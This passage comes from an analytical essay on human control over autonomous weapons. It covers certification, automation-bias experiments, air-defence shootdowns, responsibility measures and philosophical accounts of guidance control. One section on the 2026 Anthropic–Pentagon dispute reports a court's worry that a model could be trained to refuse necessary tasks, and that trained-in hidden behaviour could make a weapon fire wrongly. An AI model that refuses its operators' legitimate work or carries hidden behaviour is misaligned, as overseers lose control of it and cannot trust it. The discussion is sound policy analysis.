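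In the first layer of Cummings's two-layer scheme, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the second, the weapon's makers and military buyers must prove through rigorous testing that it can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. They must also show that it is secure against hacking. Cummings would end the legal protection that American weapons makers enjoy when their products cause accidents on the battlefield. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people.

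Cummings does not think learned image recognition meets this standard. She points to software that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions but misidentified vehicles at odd angles. A bus on its side is rare in traffic but might be common on a battlefield. These examples date from 2019 and are poor evidence about current software. More troubling is her observation that engineers do not know how to predict such mistakes or test for them, because it also applies to her own proposal to require certification. Until someone solves that problem, the requirement would in practice forbid weapons that rely on machine learning from hunting moving targets.

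Comparing a machine with people is also difficult because it requires a human error rate. The helicopter case shows how pilots can make mistakes, but not how often. If pilots misidentify 1 vehicle in 100, about 300 trials without an error would suggest that a machine is better. If they misidentify 1 in 1,000, it would take about 3,000. Testers would also have to put pilots through the same trials under similar stress.

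Cummings's best example of a weapon that already outperforms pilots is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which she says hits mapped, stationary targets with great accuracy and without machine learning. But people choose a Tomahawk's target before launch, so when used this way it is not an AWS under the ICRC's definition. Its record supports letting machines deliver weapons to targets that people have chosen, which few people dispute, but provides little evidence on whether to let machines choose the targets.

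Cummings's other historical case is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. An American aircraft hit the embassy because planners had the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. Testing and certifying the bomb would not have prevented the mistake, since the bomb went where people had sent it. Cummings replies that responsibility for such mistakes is at least clear. That is true, but it means the human decisions need as much scrutiny as the machine.

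Certification and control are also less opposed than she suggests. A certificate would have to state the test conditions, and someone would still have to decide whether the conditions at the time of use match them. Aviation authorities require autopilots to work in any foreseeable operating condition, which is feasible partly because the sky is simpler than a road. A certificate for a munition used over a road would cover narrower conditions, and the commander's judgement about whether they apply would matter more.

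### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, reliability became part of a public dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he spoke of "a basic unpredictability" that nobody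 had solved.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded mainly to the question of who decides. He said that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (San Mateo Daily Journal, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*), and that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). He did not claim in either reply that the models are reliable enough.

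The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defence work. A federal judge in California struck down one such designation in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

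The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to control, although it does not settle whether the models are reliable. Whoever trains a model can build in behaviour that its user does not want and may not be able to find by inspection. The department worried about a weapon that would refuse to fire, but such behaviour could also make a weapon fire when it should not.

Amodei's statement carries some weight because Anthropic knows its own models and was risking a large customer, but it includes no test results. It also concerns general-purpose models, and a small model that only recognises radar signals could be far more reliable at that job. In April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), there was no public evidence that the department was using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.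 Congress had not legislated on how reliable such a model would have to be.

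## Human supervisors: time, information and real influence

If tests cannot show that a weapon's software is reliable, one remedy is to have a person check its output, as the crew do in case A and the officer does in case C. The ICRC accepts supervision as a form of control but warns that it does not solve every problem. A supervisor may have too little time to judge a target, may have no information beyond what the machine has, or may accept its output every time.

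### Twenty seconds to decide

The crew in case A might have only 20 seconds to decide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, so it will hit the ship in 50 seconds. The system takes 10 seconds to track and classify the missile. The crew must decide at least 20 seconds before impact, so that the gun has time to aim, fire and try again if it misses.

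time for judgement = distance / speed − tracking time − firing time

15,000 / 300 − 10 − 20 = 20 seconds

If ten missiles arrive together and one officer judges them in turn, each gets 2 seconds.

Faster missiles leave a supervisor less time for judgement, because tracking and firing take 30 seconds whatever the missile's speed. A missile detected at 15 km and flying at 300 metres a second would arrive in 50 seconds, leaving 20 seconds for judgement. At 600 metres a second it would arrive in 25 seconds, leaving none. If the radar detected the slower missile at 30 km, the supervisor would have 70 seconds.

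An officer may be able to judge all ten missiles at a glance if they come in low and fast from the direction of an enemy ship. But 20 seconds is not long to find out why one of the ten is flying higher and slower than the rest. The crew have far more time to check for airline routes and friendly patrols before they switch the gun to automatic mode.

### What happened to air defence crews

Real crews have had trouble even with more time than this. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, and studies incidents in which four such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. The catalogue relies on public material such as manufacturers' brochures, ministry factsheets and press reports. Bode and Watts warn that much of this material is vague, that armies and companies are unlikely to publish failed tests, and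 that outsiders seldom know the rules under which a crew may fire. In automatic mode, several of the close-in systems reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes passed between when the airliner appeared on radar and the decision to fire. During that time the ship's combat system, Aegis, automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. This may be why his crew told him that the airliner was descending when the display showed it climbing.

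A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The radar data therefore did not make the mistake inevitable, and a person's judgement could determine whether a ship fired.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the Vincennes as a case of people wrongly distrusting a machine, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. But Bode and Watts report that the Pentagon's inquiry found Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to people. Aegis did have the correct altitude, though, so the crew would have done better to read its display more carefully.

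Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet, and about a week later Patriot missiles mistakenly destroyed a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

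British investigators found that the Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They also found that the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Exercises had already exposed problems with classifying targets and identifying friendly aircraft, but the operators did not know about them. The officer who made the decision was 22 and fresh out of training. The crew had a minute, three times as long as in the example above, but more time would not have helped much, because they had no other source of information and no reason to doubt what they saw.

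Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences of this kind use lethal force. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, says this requires little more in practice than "a warm body at the system's control station". After the two incidents, Patriot crews had to get permission from the air force before each engagement. This made friendly aircraft safer, but ballistic missiles, the system's main targets, arrive so quickly that, in Hawley's view, the requirement took the Patriot out of combat.

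The two remaining cases are less informative about automation. Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. The missile crew had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar, and could not reach their superiors for permission. It is unclear whether their system was in automatic mode, though Bode and Watts think manual is more likely. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing the 298 people on board. The launcher was probably working without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it. Its crew seem to have lacked information about what they were shooting at, regardless of how much they did by hand.

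Bode and Watts conclude that automation has made human control "meaningless" in some targeting decisions. In their account, operators have turned from active controllers into monitors, with too much to do in a crisis and too little the rest of the time. They add that armed forces have come to treat this reduced role as normal without debating it. They argue that, to have meaningful control, operators must understand the situation around them, how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, and must be able to question its output and abort an attack.

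These conditions would have helped the Patriot crews. But a study of disasters cannot show how often supervisors succeed, because when an officer stops a wrong shot there is no accident to investigate. The base-defence system discussed at the ICRC's 2016 meeting, for example, had gone 11 years without a report of harm to civilians. Bode and Watts also say that control at the moment of use matters more than control at earlier stages, but their cases only partly support this. Aegis had a long-range radar to give crews more time to judge, but the Vincennes lost that advantage by operating close to an airfield, so whoever sent the ship there had already limited what its crew could do.

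### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, draws a stricter conclusion from the psychology of such decisions. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks supervision by how much thinking it leaves to a person:

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
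| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if there is real deliberation |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing, because the program selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable |

The ranking depends on a distinction, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular, between fast automatic thinking and slow deliberate thinking. Stress and time pressure disrupt the slow kind, so a hurried operator falls back on the fast kind, which Sharkey says has four weaknesses:

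- It ignores ambiguity. Something that might be a target becomes one.
- It invents causes and intentions. People loading rakes onto a truck seem to be loading rifles.
- It tends to believe what it is told and to look for confirmation, so an operator accepts the computer's suggestion. Automation bias belongs here.
- It neglects missing evidence. A man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone looks around and notices the wolf that is attacking his goats.

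The officer in case C is at level 3. To support his verdict on that level, Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the software's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. Cummings has since proposed certifying weapons instead of requiring meaningful human control.

Sharkey uses the Patriot incidents as his example of level 4 and attributes them to the demands of a fast veto. However, the British account of the Tornado incident describes a crew who had a minute to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile, which sounds more like level 3. This may support his argument, since it suggests that requiring approval gives little protection when the crew trust the machine.

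Sharkey objects to level 4 partly on legal grounds, because an attack that goes ahead unless someone intervenes reverses the usual presumption in favour of civilians. This is a good objection to a munition that searches for trucks, which might be carrying civilians. It is much weaker against the ship's gun in case A, also at level 4, because an incoming missile has no civilians in it. Sharkey makes no exception for such guns, so his guidelines would forbid them too.

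### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments confirm that people often defer to machines, though how much they defer depends on who they are and what is at stake. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight pictures of places, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked as holding enemies or civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

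Participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and kept it 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed. Before hearing from the robot, they were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% in the rounds where it disagreed. If they had abandoned right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some of their own judgement. Those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with, and changing did not make them more confident. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

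These participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, so more time would not prevent this kind of deference. Someone who is only fairly sure of a memory, and who expects a robot to be good at processing images, has a sensible reason to follow its advice. The participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. Soldiers may be in the same position if nobody checks afterwards who was in the truck.

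*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article, reports an experiment in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody chose person C. When a second group heard that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, and many said this was because an AI doesn't make mistakes.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid people online to do tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, which seems to matter a lot. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. Where such experts did show bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

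In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 future officers at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets identified a target in an imaginary scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

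This is encouraging, but as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish that training made the difference. West Point may attract people who are harder to sway. The cadets were also answering a survey of about 12 minutes for a few bonus points on a course. The Patriot officer of 2003, only a little older, had a minute to decide during a war, and the army had taught him to trust the system.

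### Measuring a person's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on how much a supervisor contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. If an action X has several possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is

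H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here X is what the person does, attack or hold fire, and Y is the machine's classification of the object. (These are not the x and y of the control loop.) If the person has the final say, the score is

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

The score is an observer's uncertainty about the person's action after seeing the machine's output, divided by the observer's uncertainty before seeing it. It is 1 if the output does not reduce the uncertainty, and 0 if the output eliminates it. Douer and Meyer call this score causal responsibility and distinguish it from legal and moral responsibility.

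Suppose the software in case C labels half the vehicles it examines as targets. The officer sees them all and departs from the label 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. She then attacks half of them overall, so H(X) is 1, and

H(X | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

Her score is about 0.29. If she never departs from the label, it is 0, although the weapon cannot fire without her.

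The score measures how independent the officer is of the machine, not how good her judgement is. If she overruled 5% of the labels at random, she would still score 0.29. If she always did the opposite of what the software recommended, she would score 0, because her actions would be perfectly predictable. The formula also leaves out what is at stake. An officer who overrules the machine once in 10,000 cases scores about 0.0015, even if that one case is an airliner with 300 people on board.

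The score also depends on which decisions the analyst includes. Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles and recommends attacking 100, and the officer sees only those 100 and rejects 5. If the analyst counts only those 100, the software's recommendation, Y, is always "attack", so knowing Y removes no uncertainty about the officer's decisions and the officer scores a perfect 1. If the analyst includes the 900 vehicles that the software dismissed, the same officer scores about 0.06. An army that wanted to advertise its human control would presumably publish the first figure, but the second is more realistic because the software did nearly all the sorting.

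Douer and Meyer avoid some of these problems in their weapons example by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has information of her own. Her score still depends mostly on sensitivity, a standard measure of how well she and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, her score drops below 20%. If they are equally sensitive, it is between 40% and 80%, and highest when both are poor at the task. She also relies less on a machine whose designers had different priorities from hers. A large difference in priorities raises her score from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the machine is three times as sensitive as she is. An officer who cares much more about sparing civilians than the designers did would therefore have more influence.

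In this model, the score is the same whether the operator is in or on the loop, because she weighs the same information and makes the final decision either way. This is true only because the model ignores time. With 20 seconds left, an operator who does nothing stops the attack if she is in the loop and allows it if she is on the loop.

Still, the model's main lesson seems right, that a supervisor contributes something useful only if she has knowledge or values that the machine lacks. *Who is controlling whom?* describes an operator who must bring down a terrorist's drone before it reaches a stadium. Software calculates where the wreckage would do least harm, and the operator can confirm that site or pick another. She has something to add if she knows that there is a fair in the park today, but she can do little except agree if all she has is the software's map of where people live.

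### Gaza and Iran

Two recent wars have involved software like that in case C, though there is much more public evidence about its use than about the conduct of the officers who approved strikes. Kahn and colleagues treat it as established that Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants.

The allegation most relevant to human control is that officers had only seconds to decide on each strike that Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think this early reporting was probably wrong. Citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and do not claim to settle the matter. If they are right, the important human decision was setting the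 required level of confidence, which a commander did for many targets at once. It would still be unclear how much the officers reviewing individual targets added.

In the 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran, American forces reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, relying on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, write that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that this helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an American unit using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

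A hundredfold cut in staff suggests that fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake, but these figures do not show that anyone approved strikes carelessly. If the software saves time on collecting and sorting information, officers could use that time to check targets more thoroughly or to approve more strikes.

To work out how much the officers contributed, an investigator would need a record of everything the software examined, what it recommended and what the officers did. The investigator would also need to know which recommendations were wrong, and whether the officers rejected those more often than the right ones. A high rejection rate alone would prove little, because officers could produce one by rejecting recommendations at random. Kahn and colleagues offer no such record for either war, and they do not link any particular wrongful strike to the software.

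### If the machine is better

Some people would welcome a supervisor with little influence. Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to be better than people at many critical tasks, including telling combatants from civilians and estimating the risk to bystanders. They worry that operators with little to contribute will lose interest or interfere too much, and that both would make the results worse. This is a prediction, and their model assumes the machine's abilities instead of measuring them. Air defence incidents do not settle the question either, since the Vincennes crew misread a correct display and the Patriot crews trusted a wrong one.

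A more accurate machine may also make its supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The machine and supervisor together can still kill fewer people by mistake. Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its wary supervisor catches half the mistakes. Mistakes then get through 5% of the time. If a new version is wrong 1% of the time and the supervisor, now more relaxed, catches only a tenth of the mistakes, they get through 0.9% of the time.

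Whether she is worth keeping depends on the consequences of her mistakes. Suppose she reviews 1,000 recommendations from the new version, of which 10 are wrong, and with some effort she now catches 3 of the 10. She also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations, or about 50. In case A, those rejections let about 50 missiles get past the gun. In case C, they let about 50 lawful targets escape, at least for now, which many people would accept in exchange for preventing 3 wrongful strikes.

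## Designers, commanders and operators: whose control counts

A supervisor with two seconds and no independent information can do little to control an attack, and by then other people have already decided most of what the weapon will do. Lena Trabucco, who studies AI and international law, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the debate neglects those people. She imagines an armed drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests permission to strike. The operator is still deciding as the best moment to strike is about to pass, so the drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants.

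Most people would ask whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco would also ask about the developers, and about the planner who sent the drone there and let it strike in remote places. The engineer who wrote the part of the rule π that treated silence as a command to fire may have made the most important choice. Because of that rule, the operator could not gain time by hesitating.

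### Control over a weapon's life

Trabucco divides a weapon's life into three stages: design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. The table has more stages, covers what happens after a strike, and uses the loitering munition in case B as its example.

| Stage | Who acts | What they can still change | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and the officials who order the weapon | The sensors, the software, the radio link | Where anyone will use it, and against whom |
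| Testing and legal review | Testers and lawyers | Whether it enters service, and with what restrictions | Whether conditions in the field will match the tests |
| Planning | Staff at headquarters | The choice of weapon and the rules for using it | What will be on the road that day |
| Activation | The commander who orders the launch | The target profile, the area, the hours | Which vehicles will arrive after the launch |
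| Supervision | An operator, if there is a working link | Whether the attack continues | Whatever the sensors miss |
| Review | Investigators, and those who act on their findings | The next mission and the next version | Sometimes, who was in the vehicle |

Review counts as control, even though it cannot undo a strike, because it is how everyone else involved gets feedback. If engineers never learn that their munition hit a truck full of refugees, the munitions they build next will have the same fault.

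Choices at one stage also affect how much control people have at another. Trabucco points out that a screen can show a 95% probability that a target is an enemy, or a 5% probability that it is not. The two figures are equivalent, but an operator may react to them differently. The screen's designer therefore has some influence over a decision that the operator appears to make alone.

Heather Roff takes the broadest view of whose control counts, with levels of control before, during and after a war. Much of the control she describes in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* is authorisation. People in a chain of command hold different amounts of authority and delegate some of it to others, and Roff thinks most objections to autonomous weapon systems are really about when such delegation is permissible. She also uses the American military terms "positive control",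 the assurance that forces will carry out authorised instructions, and "negative control", the prevention of unauthorised use.

A munition could meet both standards and still kill refugees. A commander with proper authority might order the launch, no unauthorised person could have launched it, and the munition might do exactly what the order specified. Roff could reply that the rules should have forbidden a launch near that road, since she considers an AWS that breaks the rules impermissible. But human control would then be limited by the quality of the rules, and someone would still have to judge whether they suit the conditions on that road on the day of the launch.

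### The pilot who cannot see the target

Operators of ordinary weapons often have less control than people imagine. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) retells a case from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot bombs a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives information that specialists have already vetted: a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast.

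In one example, a pilot bombs a compound without ever seeing it. The aircraft's systems confirm the target, its computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb steers itself by GPS. The pilot only has to fly to the right area and authorise the release. Afterwards, forces on the ground may have to find out what the bomb hit.

Umbrello concludes that this pilot lacks meaningful control, and that it should be sought in the military organisation as a whole. He calls this the operational level of control. Planning restricts an AWS much as it restricts the pilot, so in his view even a "fully" autonomous weapon never operates without constraints. He adds a design level, at which engineers make the weapon respond to the intentions of the people who will use it. He argues that the two levels depend on each other, because planners who don't understand a weapon will choose it for the wrong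 missions and engineers who don't understand planning will build the wrong weapon. He therefore wants military planners on design teams. If both levels are sound, he thinks full autonomy is unproblematic and may even increase human control.

The bombing case supports a weaker conclusion than this because, although the pilot contributed little, other people had examined that particular compound and estimated the harm from bombing it. Nobody has examined the truck that a loitering munition finds. Replacing the pilot with software might change very little, but replacing the planners' judgement of a particular target would change a lot.

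Umbrello recognises a related limit, that planning may not provide enough control over ground-based weapons because they will often meet changing situations. He therefore suggests that any effective ban would have to treat air, ground and naval weapons separately. This distinction is not quite right, because the munition in case B flies but has the same problem as a ground weapon, since its targets are on a road with other traffic.

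### A little control each

When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Trabucco notes that it applies to control as well as blame.

Suppose testers do notice that the munition in case B mistakes water tankers for military trucks, but record this only in an annex to their report. The summary gives just the software's overall accuracy, 99.9%. A planner reads the summary and picks the munition. A liaison officer knows that an aid agency will deliver water on Tuesday, but has no reason to think that tankers are a problem. The commander launches on Tuesday, and the munition destroys a tanker. The facts needed to prevent the strike were divided among these people, so none of them could see it coming.

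Adding more people would not necessarily help. Suppose five people check a plan, and each catches half of all mistakes. If their checks are independent, only 1 mistake in 32 gets through, or about 3%. But if all five rely on the same summary, they may catch the same mistakes, in which case half would still get through, as with a single checker. Even more could get through if each person checks less carefully because four others are checking.

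Trabucco avoids claiming that the stages of a weapon's life together amount to meaningful human control. That claim would require a test for when control spread over many people is enough. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology proposed the best-known one.

### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start with the much older question of whether people are responsible for what they do if their biology, upbringing and circumstances cause their actions. Incompatibilists think responsibility would require a power to escape such causes, while compatibilists think it depends instead on how an action comes about.

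If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, handing any decision to an autonomous weapon might end human responsibility for that decision. A compatibilist can instead treat the weapon as part of the process through which a person acts.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This has two requirements:

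- **The process that leads to the action responds to reasons.** In a broad enough range of other situations, a strong reason to act differently would have made a difference. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, and know they should go out, but be unable to. Their phobia has blocked the reason.
- **The process is the person's own.** They must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person, by contrast, may respond to reasons perfectly well, but through a process that someone else has put there.

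Guidance control does not require that the person could have done otherwise at the last moment, so it is an attractive model for weapons that nobody can call back.

### Tracking and tracing

Under the tracking condition, the requirement to respond to reasons applies to people and machines together. The whole system, including the weapon and the people around it, must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many devices stand between a person and the result.

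Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Devitt also used. Tracking concerns what would happen if the facts were different. A weapon system has to track both the facts and the reasons. If there are children at the target, the system must register them and hold fire, because the commander has a reason not to kill children. If the people there are instead young men carrying explosives, whom the commander may lawfully attack, the system's behaviour should change.

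A system can give right answers without tracking the right thing. For example, a munition might attack the right trucks because it has learned to respond to the mud they are on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for some mistakes, but say that people must set a reasonable threshold for them in each use.

Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may track well enough in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Armed forces do something similar when they use an AWS only where there are no civilians.

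The tracing condition adapts the requirement that the process be one's own. At least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold that person to account for it.

People already reason this way about drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink when they knew they would drive. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead.

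Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing should ensure that somebody is in a position to prevent harm and motivated to do so, as well as identify someone to blame afterwards. They give the example of pilots, who normally defer to a collision avoidance system in an emergency. Before relying on the system, pilots should check, or have others check, that it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make such checks possible.

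Whether an instrument gives a person control can depend on what that person knows about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. A crew who know about the error can allow for it, but a new crew who don't know cannot. Similarly, a unit that has tested a munition may be able to manage its tendency to strike water tankers, but that tendency may be dangerous when the munition passes to another unit.

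### Pressing a button

These conditions explain why a person pressing a button may have no meaningful control. Suppose an officer presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. She would press it whether the targeted vehicle held soldiers or families, so her involvement does not make the system track the relevant reasons any better. If she does not know what makes the light come on, she cannot be the person who satisfies the tracing condition either.

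A system without live supervision may pass both tests if it behaves differently when the facts give people a reason to want that, and if someone who understands it accepts responsibility for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some defensive weapons may be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control.

The ship's gun in case A is a good candidate for meaningful human control. The crew want to shoot down only missiles, and on the open sea almost everything that fits the gun's target profile will be a missile. A captain who has trained with the gun, knows its faults and expects to answer for what it hits would satisfy the tracing condition. The sailor at the switch makes the arrangement safer, but it might meet both conditions without him. Near a busy airport, the same gun with the same crew could fail the tracking condition if its profile did not exclude airliners.

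In case B, a munition that targets military radars in an empty desert may also pass. One that targets trucks near a town fails on tracking if it would attack any truck of the right shape, whoever was inside. The commander might understand this limitation perfectly and take full responsibility for the launch, which would satisfy tracing but would not protect the people in the truck. A working link and an officer watching through another drone's camera could restore some tracking, because the system would then include someone able to notice the families and stop the attack.

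In Case C, the officer's control depends on what she would do if the software were wrong. If she would notice from her own information that a truck belonged to an aid agency, and would reject the strike, she improves tracking. She would get credit under Douer and Meyer's responsibility score even for overruling the software at random, but this would not improve tracking, because a random choice does not respond to reasons. The tracing condition is met only if she understands how the software tends to go wrong, or if somebody else in the chain understands this and accepts responsibility.

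### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when people hand control to a machine and nobody is properly responsible for the harm it does. As Veluwenkamp (2022) recounts, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the idea prominent in 2007. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, found none satisfactory, and concluded that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons.

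Veluwenkamp distinguishes the worry that nobody is responsible from the worry that somebody is responsible but nobody can find out who. People often confuse the two. If one of 200 engineers carelessly introduced a fault and left no record, that engineer is responsible even though no investigator can identify them. Better records would help in such a case, but they would not make anyone responsible if nobody already was.

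A gap can appear even when everyone acts in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, because they lack training or experience. As a result, no one both understands the weapon and takes responsibility for its use. The strike on the water tanker follows the same pattern.

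A state could try to close the gap by declaring the commander responsible for everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that this may be unfair and hard to enforce, since criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to consider before using an AWS. The general would need to assess:

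- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be present
- whether it can comply with IHL in that particular place
- whether the mission needs closer supervision
- whether staff could switch it off immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained.

The list is a reply to Mark Roorda, who argued that commanders can keep an AWS under control by following existing NATO targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that commanders will understand a weapon well enough just because a procedure requires it.

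Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. A sceptic could say that anyone who uses a weapon without knowing what it will do is responsible for taking the risk. This argument is convincing for a reckless commander, but less so for one who reasonably trusted a misleading test summary. The sceptic might answer that some deaths in war are accidents, as when a shell with a hidden defect falls short. But the tanker strike was different, because the army already had the information that could have prevented it. It seems fair to hold the army or the state responsible for failing to bring that information together, even if no individual deserves punishment.

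### Whose reasons, and whose understanding

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a weapon should respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on the case, and that the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators and policymakers may count as well as those of operators. They also accept the surprising result that a weapon is under meaningful human control when a commander knows it cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. In that case, they argue, the weapon responds to her reasons and she is clearly responsible.

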